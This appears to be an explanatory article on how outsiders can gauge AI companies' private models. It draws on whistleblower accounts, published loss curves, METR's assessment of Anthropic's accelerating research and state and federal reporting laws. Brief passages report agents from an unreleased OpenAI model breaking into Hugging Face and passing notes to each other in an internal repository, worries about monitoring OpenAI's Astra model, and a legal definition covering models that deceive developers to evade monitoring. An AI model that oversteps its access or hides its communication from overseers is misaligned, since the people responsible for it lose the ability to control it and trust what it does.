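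METR thought the report's evidence did not support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported using it to do so. The lack of reports was informative because the model was on sale, and a customer who had automated such research would have had good reason to say so. For an unreleased model, a lack of reports would be much weaker evidence.

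### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Employees often own shares in their company, and those shares may be worth more if investors believe its private models are extraordinary. Some people Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Others said that people who strongly believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Company researchers replied, in effect, that they had seen the progress, while academics were still repeating objections that had already proved wrong. Both groups may be right, since people who join because they believe in rapid progress also see evidence that academics do not.

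Listeners who know about these incentives may dismiss a sincere warning. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote that people often dismiss urgent claims about AI "as hype when they come from industry", according to Fortune (2024). He hoped others would take him more seriously at a nonprofit. He also said OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish.

A witness is more believable if speaking costs them money. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned about unsafe practices and the danger of underestimating AI's capabilities, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported. He gave up his equity to leave, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). This suggests he was sincere,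 but he may still have been wrong, and he may not have seen an unusually strong model.

Employees who stay have more to lose by speaking, as a dispute at OpenAI showed the following month. The company had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

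OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not disclose what the researchers had done.

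The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and its IT department had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

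Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the company's evidence. Under either account, the dismissals could make employees more cautious about talking to outsiders, including evaluators invited by the company. Whistleblower laws protect some reports of danger, but they may not protect an employee who wants to disclose how capable the next model is. A lack of warnings from OpenAI's staff after the dismissals is therefore weaker evidence that they have nothing to warn about.

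Employees who fear being fired have a reason to speak anonymously. Anonymity makes it safer for them to tell the truth, but also to exaggerate, since an unnamed source won't damage their reputation by being wrong. Readers also can't easily tell whether several anonymous sources got their information from the same person.

### Several reports from one source

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a private model at least a year ahead of its best public one. An employee then says that it does. Employees would sometimes say this even if it were false, but suppose they are three times as likely to say it if it is true. This factor of 3 is called the likelihood ratio. The odds before the report were 1 to 9, and the report multiplies them by 3:

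1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%

If three employees reach the same conclusion independently, for example because each has tested the model, the odds increase by a factor of 3 three times:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a probability of 75%

If all three employees are repeating what one colleague told them, the second and third reports add nothing, and the probability stays at 25%. If two of them rely on the same colleague and the third has tested the model, the probability rises to 50%. In all of these cases, a journalist could truthfully write that three employees had confirmed the story.

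If Axios's 24 sources each provided independent evidence of this strength, the odds would rise from 1:9 to about 31 billion:1. No set of interviews could justify such certainty, so at least some of the evidence must overlap.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger's agreement is significant because he was speaking against his employer's interests while still working there. But colleagues see the same demonstrations, attend the same meetings and read the same internal messages. The two men may therefore have based their views on much the same evidence, so they should count as fewer than two independent witnesses.

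The Axios sources described two companies, which makes it less likely that they all relied on the same information. But rumours travel between the companies, and Buck says he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. A source at Anthropic who describes OpenAI's best model may be repeating something a source at OpenAI has already told the journalist.

Journalists could help readers by saying how many of their sources had used the model and how many had only heard about it. Sources could also help by giving test scores or release dates rather than saying a model is "far more powerful", because outsiders can later check specific claims and decide how far to trust the same source next time.

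## Internal measurements and inside assessments

Employees who call a private model "far more powerful" than the public ones rarely quantify the claim. Outsiders got some numbers in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' loss curves and Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. These figures cover models that nobody outside the companies can test, but the companies still chose what to measure and how much to show.

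### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's chart of 22 November gives the pretraining loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the results. From 2022 to February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

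Outsiders had long argued about whether pretraining had stopped producing gains, but they had no data from the leading companies to settle the question. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still producing gains.

The acceleration is surprising because steady growth in computing power should make the curve flatten. Researchers usually describe the relationship with a scaling law:

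loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, E is the lowest loss any model could reach on the test text, and A and α are constants estimated from earlier training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above E, so the drops get smaller. If a model's loss is 0.40 above E and each tenfold increase removes a fifth of that gap, the next three drops are 0.08, 0.064 and 0.051. If the curve gets steeper, either the company's compute grew much faster than before or the company found ways to get more out of each operation.

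Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with powerful abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on his post. He expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, including some that nobody can test for yet. A model starting at 0.76 would need about five months to reach the middle of that range at the new pace, and more than three years at the old one.

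He also acknowledges that nobody knows the floor, E, for this text. A fall from 0.76 to 0.74 removes an eighth of the avoidable loss if E is 0.60, but less than a twentieth if E is 0.30. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much avoidable loss is left, or what share of it each drop of 0.01 removes.

### Why the loss fell so fast

AI may have begun to improve pretraining. According to 杨, Pachocki writes that models are starting to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. But overfeed.news reports that he also wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He probably would not have written this if he thought AI had already caused such an avalanche in February 2026.

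gw, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). People who follow the industry already knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

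OpenAI's own figures give some support to the explanation that the company stood still and then caught up, which would produce a sharp bend even if its research never sped up. METR's first line falls by 0.022 a year, or about 0.08 over the three and a half years before the bend. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, so most of the progress before 2026 must have come near the start. If the model with a loss of about 0.76 dates from the autumn of 2026, the average fall since GPT-4 was about 0.04 a year, twice the pace of METR's first line and just over a quarter of the pace of its second.

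The bend could also be partly an artefact of the test, which measures how well models predict code. AI companies have focused much of their recent training on programming, and a model trained on more code like OpenAI's will predict it better without necessarily improving at anything else. The chart also has only 13 models, so the slope since February depends on very few points.

### Anthropic's curve and the indices that did not bend

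Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, helps separate these explanations. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling. The companies use different test texts, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their values.

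Two companies using different tests both saw some acceleration, so a quirk of OpenAI's test probably doesn't explain all of it. gw's explanation would predict the smaller acceleration at the company whose loss had kept falling. Under that explanation, AI could still have helped somewhat at both companies, but the sevenfold acceleration is a poor estimate of how much.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. If models had suddenly begun to improve seven times as fast, their scores on capability indices should have shown it, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows an acceleration in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they write while working through a problem. A company can improve this ability without changing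 the loss, and both indices give models considerable freedom in how much they write. Techkoll points out that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and that the three researchers present the idea only as a possible explanation.

Suppose a company's index score rises by 14 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 12 of those points come from better use of output tokens and two from better pretraining. In 2026, four come from output tokens and ten from pretraining. The index rises in a straight line, but the loss curve bends sharply between the two years. OpenAI's history roughly fits this pattern. The gain between GPT-4o and o3 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, and the loss began to fall quickly only in 2026.

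Kaplan reports the same thing at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved results on the capability index but barely changed loss. He still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more skeptical of Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on loss limits and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Lorica summarises two of the problems: companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder instead, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

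A loss figure is most useful to outsiders soon after a company finishes pretraining a model, when it can give several months' notice of a stronger product.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, drew on a much wider range of internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

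Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited the researchers. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and during the assessment its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Finding rapid progress could please investors and support his warning, but it could also alarm regulators, so it is unclear whether such a finding would serve Anthropic's interests.

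This kind of access differs from an ordinary pre-release test. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to try the model on five sets of tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. In the longer assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions but did not try the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to them, and worked from Anthropic's records and interviews. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, which a company might not be able to do in a legally required audit.

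The records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which outsiders almost never learn. METR used these dates to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It also saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, so the assessment provides much less evidence about open-ended work, such as deciding which line of research to pursue.

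### The benchmark trend

The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, gives figures from the assessment and its appendix. Until 7 October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29, which is

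29 / 15 ≈ 1.9 times as fast

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval allows for errors in the models' scores but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. The results ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic has hardly accelerated, to 2.9.

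The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Without the underlying scores, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The doubling is therefore METR's judgement based on all the evidence it saw, and no one can read it off the public chart.

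### How internal models changed the trend

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that people who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's own figures gave this some support. Mythos Preview was almost six points above the company's earlier trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above it. Anthropic suggested in its August risk report that new tools and testing methods might have produced a one-time jump.

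A one-time jump and a lasting increase in pace are hard to tell apart at first. A jump of six points followed by the old pace of 15 points a year adds up to 13.5 points after six months, while a lasting pace of 29 points a year gives 14.5. After a full year, the totals are 21 and 29. The newest models are therefore the most useful for telling the two apart, and several of them were private.

METR tested the two explanations by fitting each to models up to Mythos 5 and predicting the scores of four later ones (Model 2, Model 3, Opus 5.5 and Model 4), of which only Opus 5.5 was public. 新智元 reports that the prediction of a lasting acceleration missed by an average of 1.9 points and the prediction of a single jump by 3.9. Lasting acceleration did better in 81% of the random samples METR drew from the data, which is fairly good but not conclusive evidence. According to Mowshowitz, including the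 additional internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 times.

Both explanations may be partly right. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways with help from Opus 5.5. A jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fit the data quite well. METR had ruled out a jump on its own, but not a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

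### Models 2 to 4

The appendix lists four models that Anthropic had never released. One dates from 2022. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 4 had the highest AECI score, and the simple conversion from points to months gives its lead over the two strongest public Claude models:

| Model | Access | AECI | Behind Model 4 | At 29 points a year | At 15 points a year |
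|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | Private | 178.6 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Public | 174.5 | 4.1 points | 1.7 months | 3.3 months |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Public | 172.5 | 6.1 points | 2.5 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic's public-internal gap was thus about 1.7 months of progress at its recent pace, or 3.3 months at its slower pace before October 2025. The first figure is a better estimate of how soon Anthropic could make the same gain again. dprkay guesses that Model 4 belongs to the Mythos family. If so, the 6.1-point gap may be the fairer measure of how much that family had improved since its last public version.

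The scores may somewhat understate the gap. Model 4 scored above 50% on all 15 benchmarks that Anthropic gave it, while Opus 4.6 had not done so on several of them nine months earlier. A test stops distinguishing between strong models when they answer nearly everything correctly. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope (0.21), a model 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 96%, and a model 20 points above it 98.5%. If some questions are faulty, neither model can get full marks and the difference disappears. According to 新智元, METR found such problems, or a few extremely hard questions, in three of the 15 benchmarks, and removing them raised Model 4's score by 1.1 points. 新智元 also reports that Anthropic's tests had not used enough tokens to get the most out of the model.

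The earlier private models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, were closer to the public ones. They scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay noticed that they share their dates with public models on METR's chart, and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models.

This is a rare chance to check how companies describe their models. If METR's Model 2 is the model Anthropic described in August, the "noticeable improvement" Anthropic announced then amounted to about three weeks on the index. The Axios sources who spoke of "far more powerful" models in November are unlikely to have meant a gap that small. They may have been describing a model newer than Model 4, or strengths that benchmarks don't measure.

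### A late arrival rather than a new acceleration

The AECI can show that Anthropic's progress sped up, but not why. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's comment thread that began in 2024, challenges the idea that AI was responsible. The industry's record scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Separating the companies shows that this acceleration came from OpenAI, which then held the record for a while. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. This change is visible in the ordinary index, without any internal models.

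If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the industry should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its pace once. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's doubling may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, whose effect arrived a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

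The objection is strongest for the start of the acceleration, and METR partly accepts it. Brinsa reports that METR thought much of the early speed-up probably had other causes and that AI had become the main one by October 2026. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before the acceleration may also make the later rise look larger. But the straight line since October 2025 doesn't show that AI became the main cause. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so a new training method can apparently keep producing gains for years.

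Future scores could help show which explanation is right. If better models speed up the work on their successors, the AECI should eventually rise by more than 29 points a year. If Anthropic has only adopted a method that OpenAI already had, the pace should hold steady or slow as the gains from that method run out. A new acceleration in OpenAI's scores would favour the first explanation, because OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research.

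### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and called this guess substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Under the low estimate, in which the pace rose to 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times.

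METR ruled out a surge in training compute as the cause of the acceleration because, as 新智元 reports, Anthropic's training compute grew more slowly after October 2025 than before. An outsider who counted chips would have missed the acceleration. METR was less confident about the role of the remaining candidates, which were AI assistance, more researchers, and more computing power for running models. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause.

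Staff gave far higher estimates of their own speed in informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, which they answered with emoji reactions. They put the speedup from AI at 1.3 to 1.4 times in the spring of 2025, about five times in June 2026 with Mythos 5, and about 12 times in October with the best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measure how productive staff feel, which can differ from how much sooner the company gets results. If an experiment takes two days to write and three to run, a tool that makes the writing ten times as fast shortens the whole job from 5 days to 3.2. The researcher may well feel ten times as productive, though the job is only about 1.6 times as fast.

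In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had tried to work out Anthropic's speed-up from public figures. He started with the company's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code. If researchers once spent half their time coding and AI helped them with nothing else, a standard economic model gives their total gain as

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster researchers don't automatically get. Kwa used an estimate that overall progress grows with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55:

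2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

Kwa came close to METR's later finding without seeing internal data, although others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers with AI help wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same task. If that still holds, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold, and the overall gain is about 1.5 times. A public statistic can therefore support a useful estimate, but this one depends heavily on a single doubtful correction.

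Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction, from the doubled pace of progress to how much help researchers must be getting. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Better models come from more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and only methods have sped up, methods must advance three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods supplied two thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in the search for methods, so researchers must speed up by the square of the speedup in methods. To allow for uncertainty, she widens the range for methods to between two and three times as fast, which means researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Because the easy ideas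 are found first, she thinks they may now need to work about ten times as fast.

By Kwa's formula, a gain of only 3.5 times would double the pace. The difference comes mainly from how each treats computing power and the rising difficulty of new ideas. Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the 12 times in the staff polls, but the agreement is weak evidence because the polls were crude and her estimate could easily have been several times lower.

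### What outsiders had expected

Most outside experts who made predictions had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. After its eleven weeks, METR described a factor of 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, as low but not surprising.

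In a March survey, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in their own output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four hours in each hour. Kwa's formula implies that such a gain would have about doubled the pace of progress. The scepticism may have been right in April, when Anthropic said AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling. By September, the document Anthropic published with Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times, so outsiders had some warning of METR's result.

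Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised. Employees had been saying for months that what they saw inside the companies worried them, and he thinks outsiders should have taken this as a sign of what the private evidence showed. His view is reasonable in hindsight, but the employees had incentives to exaggerate, and when polled, they overstated the company's acceleration several times over.

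In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects AI to automate AI research fully much sooner than he had thought, because it is already better at the work and improving faster. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating. The doubling is evidence against the view that more research labour can achieve very little without more computing power for experiments, but a shortage of computing power may still begin to hold researchers back after the next doubling.

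### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to 新智元. The published version marks its redactions, which include a whole table forecasting the scores of coming models and the analysis around it. Cotra writes that the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. The published version also lacks the analysis behind another important conclusion, that METR could see no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year.

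Readers can see only the index scores, the polls and parts of the interviews, and must trust METR about the rest. METR described the redacted evidence where it could and listed what it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. Brinsa quotes METR's acknowledgement that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of the conclusions. He admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that other laboratories could learn from the details how to go faster.

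METR's estimate of a doubling already takes the redacted evidence into account, so outsiders who raise it because of what the redactions may hide are counting that evidence twice. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. Anthropic said it redacted information that would help competitors accelerate, which fits his reading, because such information probably concerns whatever made Anthropic faster. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

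In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists the redactions among the study's main limitations but still considers the central finding significant. Without the assessment, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's account of the same question.

### Two versions of "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published that account in its August risk report. The wording mattered because of a threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

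METR's staff could compare this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but Brinsa reports that Anthropic also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

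The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. A reader could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 times, which would put the threshold years away at the old rate of progress. The private version showed that the company might already have crossed it. When a company denies having reached a round number, outsiders should therefore ask how far below that number its own estimate is.

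METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. The disagreement over the February report was different, because METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. In its review of that report, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the danger of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research, a possibility the August report then had to address.

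By early November Anthropic had changed its wording, telling investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment the same week and concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

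## Reports that laws and agreements require

Anthropic chose to let METR study its internal data and could refuse individual requests. By contrast, California has required the largest AI companies since January 2026 to tell the state about the risks of using their own models internally, and New York will require the same from January 2027. The European Union and the White House have separate arrangements. These laws and arrangements give some officials information that other outsiders lack, though almost all of it comes from the companies themselves.

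### California's reports on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

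A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. When the company releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. A model that stays inside the company doesn't need a transparency report because, under the law, a model is deployed only when a third party can use it.

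For private models, the company instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, but the company may set "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may read them. Officials may forward incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries.

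Even the officials who read the summaries may learn little about a model's general abilities. A company could accurately report that a private model adds little to the risk of a biological attack without mentioning that the model can prove famous theorems.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

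It is therefore unclear whether the law would have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents had been leaving each other notes in an internal software repository since May. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, so whether OpenAI had to report it probably depends on whether the agents deceived the company or only did something the company failed to notice.

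### New York, Brussels and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dates from December 2025, but lawmakers have since repealed and replaced the original text, according to the bill on the New York State Senate website. The new version is closer to California's law and defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These developers must send summaries about internal use every three months to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

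New York will allow only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The public will not see these reports, because they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must also register by 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

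New York will have few people to check what companies send. The state's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Two months later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

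The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies that sign its Code of Practice accept more detailed rules. When a signatory puts one of the riskiest models on the market, it must give regulators a Model Report with detailed test results. The report must also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). As of January 2026, when a company kept a model internal, regulators mainly received the company's general safety framework, which described its procedures but not what that model could do (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

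Federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

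The White House and leading companies had already agreed in August on a review of models before release. According to Nolan, a developer can hand a model to the government for up to 30 days before launch. Officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. If a company has been using a model for six months by its release date, the government will therefore examine it after five months at the earliest. A model that the company has no plans to release would not enter the review.

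The administration does not plan to publish the review's rules, so most outsiders do not know which models it covers. One reported rule would briefly limit employees' access to their own company's model during the review, whereas most of the other arrangements only call for companies to describe their internal use.

| Arrangement | Who reports | To whom | When | Which models | Does the public see it? |
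|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: internal-use summaries | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Frontier models used internally | No |
| California: transparency reports | All frontier developers | The public | By the day of release | Released frontier models | Yes, with redactions |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers; all frontier developers for incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Frontier models, including private ones | No, except transparency reports on released models |
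| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Makers of the riskiest general-purpose models | EU regulators | On market entry and after material changes; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Full reports only for models on the market | Mostly not |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Auditors they hire | Auditors in place by 31 December 2026 | Covers internal controls, not particular models | No legal duty to publish |
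| Federal review (voluntary) | Developers that take part | Administration officials | Up to 30 days before release | Advanced closed models | No |

### Models that fall outside the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, one-time checks of systems that keep changing, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

The scope of a law often depends on the word "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal texts and found that the word could usually be read to include internal use. California and New York instead limit it to use by third parties and add separate duties for internal use. Kwon and Casper object that companies must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines that word. In California, this ambiguity affects only that review. The duty to send summaries doesn't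 depend on extensive use.

The numerical thresholds may matter more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. This estimate is very uncertain, but if it is right, one of the strongest models of 2025 was a third below California's threshold. As training becomes more efficient, more powerful models could fall below it.

The revenue threshold could exempt a company that keeps all its models private, because such a company has nothing to sell. It could raise billions from investors, train an extremely capable model and still have revenue below $500 million. California would then not require it to publish a framework or send summaries about internal use. New York now uses a revenue test too, so the company could avoid the main reporting duties in both states.

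European law may cover more private models, although the AI Act applies to a general-purpose model only once a company places it on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the maker's own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models that companies use internally for real work. They also argue that the Act's exemption for scientific research should not cover using AI to develop commercial models. Nobody has yet tested either argument.

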